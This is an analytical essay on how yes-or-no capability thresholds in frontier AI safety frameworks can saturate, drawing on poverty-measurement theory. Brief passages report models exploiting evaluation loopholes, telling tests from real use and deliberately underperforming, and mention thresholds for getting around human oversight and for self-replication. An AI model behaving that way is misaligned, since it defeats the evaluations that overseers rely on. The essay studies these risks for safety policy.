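# How yes-or-no safety thresholds for AI can report success too early

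## What a safety threshold measures and how it can saturate

International statistics count a household as having access to electricity if it has enough to power a basic light and charge a phone. In Our World in Data's *Definition* of the term (2021), Hannah Ritchie calls this "a very low threshold", since a household can meet it and still be unable to run a refrigerator. AI companies judge their models in a similar way. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's listed levels of dangerous capability counts as posing an acceptable risk, and Google may develop it further and release it. Electricity supply and model capability both vary by degree, but these thresholds reduce each to a yes or no.

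A yes-or-no safety threshold is easy to check and act on, but it can indicate success while much of the problem remains. How this happens depends on what the threshold measures and which side of it counts as good.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The same model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and translate a letter. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Google decides which models count as frontier by comparing them with its own other models, so the standard changes with every generation.

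A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for detecting and handling severe risks from frontier AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea, twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and describe their thresholds in it. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists the few dangers that frameworks cover: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions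 or rapidly improve themselves.

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Developers could instead use a compute threshold, which is based on how much computation went into training a model. This is simple to measure but only loosely related to danger. They could also use a risk threshold, which limits the estimated probability and size of the harm itself, much as aviation regulators cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability as the compromise between the two because it is closer to harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. Capability is still an indirect proxy, because two models of equal ability can pose very different risks if one company releases its model to a few vetted laboratories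 and the other to everyone.

Most of these thresholds are described in words. Google writes its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimal set of capabilities the model would need for each. Misuse thresholds are usually based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Companies word their thresholds differently, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one.

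Some safeguards, or "mitigations" as the frameworks often call them, keep users from getting dangerous help from a released model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, monitors what people ask, or checks who they are. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals.

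An if-then commitment ties safeguards to the threshold by requiring safeguards Y if a model has capability X. The developer delays release or further development until those safeguards are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this "tripwire" capability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. Because abilities can grow between tests, some developers add an earlier alert threshold that leaves time to respond.

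A framework of this sort therefore requires two yes-or-no decisions. The first is whether the model has reached the capability threshold. If it has, the second is whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough. This second decision concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, as opposed to the inherent risk of the model without them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this reliance on thresholds with older practice in risk management, where a common principle requires safety risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle requires further reductions for as long as they are reasonably practicable, whereas a developer that meets a threshold has met its commitment even if it could practicably reduce the risk further.

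### When an indicator saturates

A binary indicator has two values, while a graded measure has several ordered levels or a continuous scale. Either can saturate, which means that nearly every case gets the same reading, so the measure no longer tracks differences that matter.

Researchers know the problem best from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare their models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when the best models' scores are too close for any statistical test to reliably separate them and are also approaching the highest level that looks attainable. If the scores are that close but still far below that level, they call it stagnation, which better models or a less noisy benchmark may end.

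They also turn the closeness of the scores into a number. Take the top five models, with $s_1$ the best score and $s_5$ the fifth, on a benchmark of $n$ questions. The gap between them, divided by its approximate standard error, is

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

and the saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the gap vanishes into the noise. (The inner $\sqrt{n}$, where a textbook would have $n$, keeps very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison.) On a benchmark of 400 questions, top scores running from 95% down to 93% give an index of about 0.93. Scores running from 80% down to 50% give about 0.01.

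The index is of limited use for safety because it depends on the gap between the scores and hardly at all on their height, a limitation Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in other terms. Five models bunched between 40% and 38% on the same benchmark would get 0.98. Either cluster is equally unhelpful for choosing the best model. For judging whether any of the models is dangerous, however, a cluster near the bottom of the scale is informative because all five have failed, while a cluster near the top may be no help at all.

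### Minimum standards and capability thresholds run in opposite directions

A minimum standard is a level that counts as success once reached, such as having an electricity connection or a required set of safeguards. If the standard is low, nearly everyone soon meets it, and the indicator no longer distinguishes a household with one lamp from one with a washing machine. Similarly, if a safety standard requires only that developers install a filter for dangerous requests, then once every developer has one, they all pass, whether their filters stop nearly all determined attackers or hardly any.

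With a capability threshold, success means the model has *not* reached it. If the threshold is high, models therefore count as "safe" for a long time, whether they are weak or fairly dangerous.

In a hypothetical example, ten households score 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 on a scale of electricity service from 0 to 100, and ten models have the same scores on a scale of dangerous capability. A household passes if it scores at or above the threshold, while a model passes if it scores below.

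| Line drawn at | Households that pass | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 60 | 4 | 6 |
| 90 | 1 | 9 |

A framework contains both minimum standards for safeguards and capability thresholds. An early pass can result from setting the standards too low or the thresholds too high, so a developer looking for an easy pass would do both. Advice to "raise the bar" would help with the safeguards but do harm if applied to the capability thresholds.

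Progress also pushes the two indicators in opposite directions. As a country grows richer, households reach the minimum standard and continue to count as successes. As models improve, they cross the capability threshold and stop counting as successes. The capability threshold is informative around the time a model crosses it. After that, a model just over the threshold and one far beyond it get the same result until a higher threshold is added. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, addresses this by having signatories define at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached. Adding a threshold distinguishes between models again, but the new threshold can also be set too high, which was the original problem.

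A high capability threshold is not necessarily a mistake. Strong safeguards cost money and inconvenience legitimate users, and if-then commitments are appealing partly because they don't impose those safeguards on models that don't pose the relevant danger. A threshold is too high only if it is above the point at which serious harm becomes a real possibility. Finding that point requires assessing risk as well as measuring capability.

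### Rule-out tests

To apply a capability threshold, a developer needs to know how capable a model is. A direct test would be to give determined novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Developers cannot run that experiment, so they mostly use a quicker test, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a task strictly easier for the model than the one they fear. A typical example is a set of biology questions, since a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser on weapons.

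This is a rule-out test, in which a model's failure is meant to show that it is below a capability threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer must establish for this argument to work. The developer needs proxy tasks that are good enough indicators that any system unable to do them is also unable to carry out the harmful plan. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on the tasks themselves, and there must be grounds for thinking that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it existed. The system must also remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even though people may modify it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states the central assumption as a logical condition that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a system could cause the harm without the proxy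 skill, its failure at the proxy proves little.

If any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task, then a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. But a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Once models score near the maximum, developers can no longer use the test to rule out danger, which leaves them in what Anthropic (2026) calls a "zone of ambiguity".

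That outcome follows from making the test easier than the feared task, since any model on its way to the threshold will pass the test first. A harder test would stay useful for longer, but if it is harder than the dangerous task, a model could fail it and still be dangerous. A rule-out test therefore stops being useful before models reach the threshold, perhaps well before.

A capability threshold set too high wrongly indicates that a model is safe, whereas a saturated rule-out test gives no verdict. The consequences then depend on what the developer does without one. If it adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, it loses money and convenience when the model is harmless. If it instead waits for proof that the model has crossed the threshold, it proceeds without those safeguards even though the test has not ruled out the danger.

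### Saturation, gaming and error

People who distrust an indicator are often thinking of gaming, which is a different fault from saturation. Someone games an indicator when they have an interest in the result and change the reading without a matching change in what it stands for. For example, a developer that trained a model on a benchmark's own questions would be gaming the benchmark. Models can do something similar without being asked. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

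Measurement error can occur without such an interest. Barnett and Thiergart discuss weak elicitation, in which evaluators fail to draw out everything a model can do, perhaps because they did not try the right post-training improvements, and wrongly conclude that it lacks a capability. Evaluators can also overestimate a model, as when it answers from memory of similar problems. A model that deliberately underperforms during testing is gaming the test and also causing a measurement error, because the result is a false negative.

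Saturation differs from gaming and measurement error because it would still happen if everyone were honest and every instrument perfect. The household with a basic light and a phone charger does have them, and the survey recorded this correctly, but the record doesn't show how little that is. Secret test questions and more skilful elicitation make results more accurate, but they don't help when the accurate results are all the same. Better elicitation can even make a rule-out test saturate sooner, because it raises the scores.

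Evidence from other fields is useful because frontier safety frameworks date only from 2023, and developers lack the historical failure data that industries such as aviation use to set limits. Electricity and poverty statisticians have used single minimum thresholds for much longer, and their records can be used to compare those thresholds with graded measures of the same people.

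## Theory: what a yes-or-no line leaves out

In the early 1970s, economists who measured poverty argued mainly about where to draw the line. Amartya Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, turned to the next step, which was to summarize the poverty of those below the line in a single number. Most researchers used the headcount ratio, H, which is the share of the population below the line, however far below it they are. Economists in India were then debating whether rural poverty had grown, and Sen noted that they took great care over their consumption data and price indices but relied almost entirely on H.

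The headcount ratio adds up one yes-or-no judgment per person, so it has the faults of a binary indicator. Most of the reasoning about those faults would apply to any quantity that varies by degree.

### Three measures from one formula

Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, put H and two graded measures into one formula. For $N$ people with incomes $y_i$ and a poverty line $z$,

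$$P_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y_i<z}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^a$$

The sum covers only people below the line. The fraction in brackets is a person's shortfall as a share of the line, so it is 0.5 for someone living on half of $z$. The exponent $a$ sets how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one.

If $a$ is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the result is H. If $a$ is 1, each poor person counts in proportion to their shortfall, and the result is the poverty gap, the average shortfall across the whole population when everyone above the line counts as zero. If $a$ is 2, the result is the squared gap, in which a person with twice the shortfall counts four times as much.

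*The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (2010), a retrospective by the three economists, describes how they arrived at the formula. Thorbecke was advising Kenya's government on a plan to reduce malnutrition, and researchers could calculate from a new survey how many calories each household lacked. Sen's 1976 paper had proposed an index that combined H with the average shortfall and inequality among the poor, but nobody could split that index consistently by region. $P_a$ avoids this problem because the national figure is the average of the regional figures, weighted by population.

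Suppose ten people live on 1, 2, 2.8, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 30 dollars a day, and the poverty line is 3 dollars a day, the World Bank's current level for extreme poverty. Three people are below the line, so H is 30%. Their shortfalls are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/15 of the line. These add up to 1.067, and dividing by ten gives a poverty gap of 0.107. The table shows what four separate changes would do.

| Change | H | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
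|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.107 | 0.0560 |
| Give 0.3 to the person at 2.8 | 20% | 0.100 | 0.0556 |
| Give 0.3 to the person at 1 | 30% | 0.097 | 0.0437 |
| Take 0.2 from the person at 1 and give it to the person at 2.8 | 20% | 0.107 | 0.0649 |
| Raise all three to 3.1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

### Depth and distribution below the line

Sen set out two conditions that a reasonable poverty measure should meet. One, the monotonicity axiom, is that measured poverty must rise if someone below the line loses income. H doesn't meet this condition. If the poorest person's income in the example drops from 1 to 0.5, H stays at 30%, while the poverty gap rises to 0.123.

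The transfer axiom requires a poverty measure to rise when someone below the line gives income to anyone richer. But if the person at 1 gives 0.2 to the person at 2.8, H falls to 20% because the second person reaches the line, even though the poorest person is now poorer. The poverty gap doesn't change, because one person's loss cancels the other's gain. Of the three measures, only the squared gap rises. A graded measure can therefore still miss something important, depending on how it weights the grades.

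The choice of measure also affects who gets help. Suppose an agency has 0.3 a day to spend. If it gives the money to the person at 2.8, H falls to 20% and the gap falls to 0.100. If it gives the money to the person at 1, the gap falls further, to 0.097, but H stays at 30%. An agency with a target for H would therefore help the person at 2.8, who needs the money least of the three.

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved that this holds generally. To reduce H as far as possible, an agency with a limited budget should start with the richest of the poor, who are the cheapest to lift over the line. To reduce the squared gap, it should start with the poorest. The poverty gap gives no guidance, as long as the agency takes nobody beyond the line. (In the example, giving to the person at 2.8 reduces the gap by less only because the last 0.1 takes that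 person past it.)

Foster and colleagues call the policy that follows from H "remarkably regressive". They also describe how Mexico's government avoided it. Its cash-transfer programme, Progresa, which began in 1997, aimed to minimise the squared gap, and the law that set it up contains the formula.

### Nothing above the line counts

The last row of the table shows a different problem. Raising all three poor people to 3.1 would cost 3.5 a day and bring H to zero, but seven of the ten people would still be living on less than 8.30, the highest of the World Bank's standard poverty lines. The poverty gap and the squared gap would also fall to zero, so the graded measures don't show this either.

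All three measures satisfy the focus axiom, under which a change in the income of someone above the line must not affect measured poverty if that person stays above it. The axiom is meant to keep the measure about the poor, since without it a rise in millionaires' incomes could offset hunger. But the measures still saturate once everyone is above the line, even if they grade the people below it.

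A small general rise in incomes shows how H saturates. If everyone gains a small amount $\delta$, then in a large population

$$\Delta H \approx -f(z)\,\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta P_1 \approx -\frac{H}{z}\,\delta$$

where $f(z)$ is the density of people right at the line. The change in H depends only on the people about to cross. The change in the poverty gap depends on everyone below the line, since all their shortfalls shrink.

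In the ten-person example, suppose all incomes grow by the same percentage. Growth of 5% leaves H at 30%. At a little over 7%, the person at 2.8 reaches the line and H drops to 20%. It stays there until incomes are 50% above their starting level, then stays at 10% until they have tripled. After that H is zero, and further growth cannot change it. Because H changes only when someone reaches the line, an agency with a target for H would concentrate on people just short of it.

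Pritchett (2003), in *Who is not Poor?*, worked out what this implies for development policy. If 6% of a country's people are below the poverty line, only about a sixteenth of any uniform improvement reaches "the poor", and the rest doesn't count. A low line may support the claim that at least a certain number of people are poor, but Pritchett points out that it also encourages people to wrongly conclude that *only* that number are poor.

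Pritchett and Viarengo (2026), in *Raising the Bar*, describe the problem as treating "likes like unlikes" and "unlikes like likes". People just above and just below the line live almost identically, but only gains to those below it count. Gains to someone just above the line count for nothing, the same as gains to the rich. Pritchett and Viarengo propose a much higher line as a partial remedy, but economists disagree about this proposal.

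Another remedy is to use more lines. If $H(t)$ is the headcount ratio with the line drawn at $t$, the poverty gap is its average over every possible line between zero and $z$:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{z}\int_0^z H(t)\,dt$$

In the example, H is 0% for lines up to 1, then 10% up to 2, 20% up to 2.8 and 30% up to 3. Averaging these over the whole range gives 0.107 again. This kind of graded measure is therefore the average of many yes-or-no indicators, and adding a few well-placed lines to a single indicator would recover part of the missing information. But the lines have to cover the range in question, because lines below 3 can't distinguish a person at 3.1 from a person at 30, however many there are.

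Using many lines also guards against choosing one that flatters the result. Foster and colleagues report a theorem by the economist Anthony Atkinson that if one population has a lower headcount ratio than another at every line within a range, a broad class of graded measures will rank the two populations the same way for any line in that range. Comparing the populations at a single line doesn't guarantee this agreement.

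### The same arithmetic for AI models

The AI counterpart of the focus axiom is to treat every model below a capability threshold as acceptable, no matter how close it is to the threshold or how many other models are below it.

In an invented example, ten models are below a capability threshold, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a severe incident in a given year. One model is above the threshold, with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one of the ten causes an incident is

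$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{10} \approx 4.9\%$$

The threshold has sorted the models correctly, since the one that failed is four times as dangerous as any of the others. Yet the ten models that passed are together more likely to cause an incident than the one that failed, and even five of them would be.

The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, so that an incident with one model doesn't change the chance of an incident with another. That could easily be wrong, because the models may share a flaw or the same attackers may try them all. In the extreme case, where either all ten models cause an incident or none does, the chance of at least one incident is only 0.5%, less than the 2% for the single model. The *expected number* of incidents doesn't depend on independence. It is 0.02 a year for the single model and 0.05 for the ten, even in the extreme case, because a bad year would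 then bring ten incidents at once.

Poverty measures can also miss growth in the number of poor people. They satisfy a condition called replication invariance, which means that duplicating every person in a country leaves its measured poverty unchanged. Foster and colleagues give the example of Sub-Saharan Africa, where the share of people living on less than 1.25 dollars a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005, while the number of people below that line rose from 212 million to 388 million. Likewise, a developer that judges one model at a time will reach the same verdict on the tenth as on the first, even though the total risk has grown.

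The incentive to concentrate on cases near the line also applies here, especially to minimum standards for safeguards. If a regulator counts how many developers meet a standard, the easiest way to raise the count is to help those that narrowly fail. The developer with the weakest safeguards may pose the greatest danger, but bringing it halfway to the standard would not change the count.

### The case for a single trigger

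A developer must eventually release a model or hold it back, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a "go/no-go" decision in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Even with a graded score, someone would still have to pick the score at which to hold a model back. If nobody picks it in advance, the developer will pick it when it has a finished product and a strong interest in releasing it. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits beforehand helps prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and makes a company more likely to act on its own findings. Their argument is about risk thresholds, but it applies just as well to capability thresholds.

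A trigger also needs to be easy to check. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. By that standard, a rough measure that people can apply may be better than a refined one they can't. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

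Simple indicators are also easier to understand. An H of 30% means that three people in ten are poor, whereas a squared gap of 0.056 means little unless compared with another squared gap. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their own measure and note that H remains the most widely used measure of poverty, even though it fails basic criteria.

These are good reasons to have a trigger, but they don't require the underlying measurement to be binary. A doctor who prescribes a drug above a certain blood pressure still writes down the pressure. The response doesn't have to be binary either. Pritchett notes that American welfare programmes usually scale benefits to a household's income relative to the poverty line and phase them out well above it. A developer could similarly strengthen monitoring or restrict access by degrees, even if the decision to release a model is yes or no.

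A line has a deeper justification if the harm itself has a step in it. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures*, separate "the loss from being poor" from "the loss from being poorer". They draw on Adam Smith's remark that a day-labourer in the Europe of Smith's time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. On their reading, someone who is a penny short of the price suffers the full shame. H captures only this fixed loss and the poverty gap only the variable one, so they propose a measure that includes both:

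$$P_{a,\delta} = \delta H + P_a$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the fixed loss, not a rise in income as before. Suppose an agency has 0.2 to spend in the ten-person example, with $a$ equal to 2. It should help the poorest person if $\delta$ is below about 0.08, and bring the person at 2.8 up to the line if $\delta$ is higher. Helping those nearest the line can therefore be the right policy, rather than a distortion, if crossing the line matters enough.

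Whether poverty has such a step is disputed. Watts (1969), in *An Economic Definition of Poverty*, argued that poverty is "not really a discrete condition" and that families 5% above the line are not much better off than families 5% below it. Even a real step would only be a reason to count crossings. Ignoring gains above the line would also require extra income to stop mattering there. Pritchett and Viarengo review studies of income and life satisfaction and find no point anywhere near the usual poverty lines where it does.

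Some AI harms may come closer to having a step, where danger jumps at a certain level of capability. If a weapon takes five stages to make and a novice can already manage four, a model adds to the danger only if it can help with the fifth, and then it may add a great deal. But if the novice finds all five stages hard, with the same independent chance of success at each, the danger rises steeply without a jump. When a model raises the chance per stage from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing the weapon goes from 3% to 33%. At 95% per stage, it is 77%. A threshold anywhere on this slope will have some serious risk below it.

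### How risk varies with capability

Which of these patterns is closer to the truth is an empirical question. Economists can choose the exponent $a$ in the poverty formula to express how much worse they judge deep poverty to be, but nobody can choose how the chance of disaster depends on a model's capability. The 0.5% in the example of the ten models was invented. If it were 0.1%, the ten together would have a 1% chance of an incident, half that of the model above the threshold. If risk is negligible until just before the threshold, a yes-or-no indicator loses very little information.

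Capability is also harder to put on a scale than income. Four dollars are twice two dollars, but a model that scores 80% on a test isn't twice as capable as one that scores 40%, and adding harder questions would change the distance between them. A headcount depends only on which models are above the threshold, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't affect it. A gap is meaningful only if distances on the scale are meaningful. Foster and colleagues raise this problem for data on health and education and ask whether researchers must "retreat to a headcount ratio" when they have only an order. They leave the question open. A graded measure of AI capability could therefore seem more precise than it is, although separate counts at several ordered levels would avoid the problem.

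Researchers have begun to estimate the relationship between score and harm by asking experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into factors, such as the tactics an attacker needs, the probability of success with each, and the damage that follows. Its baseline is the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how those factors would change with indicators such as a model's benchmark scores, and a computer simulation combines their estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for the overall risk. This makes the assumptions explicit and open to challenge, but the estimated relationship is still based on judgement rather than a record of incidents.

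Any estimate may also go out of date. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects capability thresholds to change over time, partly because society is adapting to AI. For instance, if defenders use AI to fix weaknesses in their software, a model with a given hacking ability may do less harm than it would have a year earlier. The right threshold can therefore change even when the models stay the same.

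## What the frameworks say about models below the line

A yes-or-no threshold loses less information if the developer keeps measuring models below it and publishes the results. The frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how far they require this. Google has added lower levels, OpenAI has removed some, and Anthropic now relies less on levels and more on regular reports.

Google published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026.

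### Below every level

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. It accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its levels because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to add much to the danger. This reasoning is sound if each critical level is the "minimal set of capabilities" for its route to severe harm, since a model that lacks part of the set cannot complete the route. But it holds only for the routes Google has listed, and only if an attacker needs every capability in the set.

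Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. A later version gets another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so small improvements should eventually add up to a large one.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model within its framework's scope. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. If a model is below OpenAI's first capability threshold, models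 derived from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures either.

OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. It also promises to publish capability results for each tracked risk with each major release. Outsiders can therefore see some of the changes in capability below the threshold, at least until models score near the maximum on the tests.

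Anthropic's current policy has no clause that clears a model for being below a threshold. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks in certain areas than those it has already reported on. The report must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

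The verdicts in these reports can be expressed in degrees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims. One is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and another that a severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". These judgements use words rather than numbers, but they can change from one report to the next without any model crossing a threshold.

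Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. This trigger is relative to earlier models rather than a fixed level, so it continues to apply as models improve, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement of what is "significantly" more capable.

If a framework has no threshold for a risk, no model can reach one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, which Google and OpenAI both cover. Google has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible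 to remedy. It studies some other dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform on safety tests, as "research categories" without High or Critical levels. Even a large danger may therefore lack a threshold because it is hard to measure.

### Adding levels and removing them

Google's April 2026 revision introduced "tracked capability levels" for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One of the two levels covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It involves the same kinds of attackers and the same scenarios as the critical level above it, but a smaller scale of harm. Google puts no figures on "significant" or "severe", whereas OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

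The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to work out details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Under this wording, a model reaches the level even if the evidence is merely too unclear for Google to rule this out. By contrast, Google's critical levels for misuse apply when a model "provides" the dangerous help.

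Google must assess the residual risk of a model at a tracked level before releasing it. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptably low. The new levels therefore extend some scrutiny to models that would previously have passed without it. Cyberattacks and manipulation still have one level each.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model poses a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards even during development.

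Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the revision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a company needs to be "tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems". He was writing about OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, but his argument applies equally to the removal of the Low and Medium levels. If a model had moved from Low to Medium, outsiders would have known it was becoming more dangerous before any safeguard was due. Now the model would be rated "below High" both before and after that change.

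*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another early review, was more positive about the structure, which it called more sensible than the old one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". It also expressed moderate concern about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks.

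OpenAI's reason for dropping the lower levels is good if levels exist only to trigger action, but it doesn't address their value as a record. The company could have kept Low and Medium as descriptions with no rules attached, much as a weather service reports temperatures that don't require a warning. Published test scores provide some of this record, but a reader needs to know a lot about each test to tell whether a higher score means more danger.

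The European Union's code of practice requires measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It does not require any tiers below the first dangerous one, so a single tier would be enough until a model reached it.

OpenAI handles these legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach, but may define catastrophic risk differently and depends on compute thresholds set by law. The same model could therefore be subject to two sets of definitions.

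### Approaching a level

Google sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical levels to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve new safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

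Suppose, on an invented scale, that the critical level is 80 and the alert level is 60. A model scores 62 and triggers the alert. Google investigates, decides that 62 is harmless and raises the alert level to 70. If the next model scores 69, it triggers no alert, even though it is closer to the critical level than the first model was.

The change would be right if the first alert was set too cautiously, and a developer that could never correct a false alarm would soon ignore it. But if the alert was right and the investigation was wrong, the change would be a mistake. The framework also lets Google adjust its alert thresholds, or test more often, when fast progress makes the margin inadequate. Its disclosure section does not provide for announcing these changes. That section covers only models that have reached a critical level and pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

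OpenAI has no named alert level, but it starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Its rule for Critical, the higher threshold, is stricter. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, that alone is enough to require extra safeguards during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI publicly gave a verdict between yes and no when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The earlier notice warned outsiders, which a verdict of "below Critical" would not have done.

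Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tried to set the warning distance in advance by calling for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between current models and the next threshold. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not support such predictions with confidence. The next version dropped the number and required an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This requirement reflects the limits of the science more accurately, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

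### From safety levels to Risk Reports

The rest of Anthropic's first policy was similarly precise. It sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and used the same numbers for the safeguards they needed. It also specified particular tests and required Anthropic to repeat its evaluations every three months.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, loosened much of this. The levels now referred only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, because it had found that the shorter interval encouraged frequent testing over thorough testing. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, into a "checkpoint" that led to more tests but not automatically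 to stronger safeguards. Anthropic no longer believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for stronger safeguards.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two and added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below, reasoning that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

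In May, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand by excluding sophisticated insiders. It explained that the biological and chemical threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a way around the model's refusals than from theft of its weights. That may well be correct, but the change still made a minimum standard easier to meet, and a record of only whether Anthropic met "ASL-3" would not show that.

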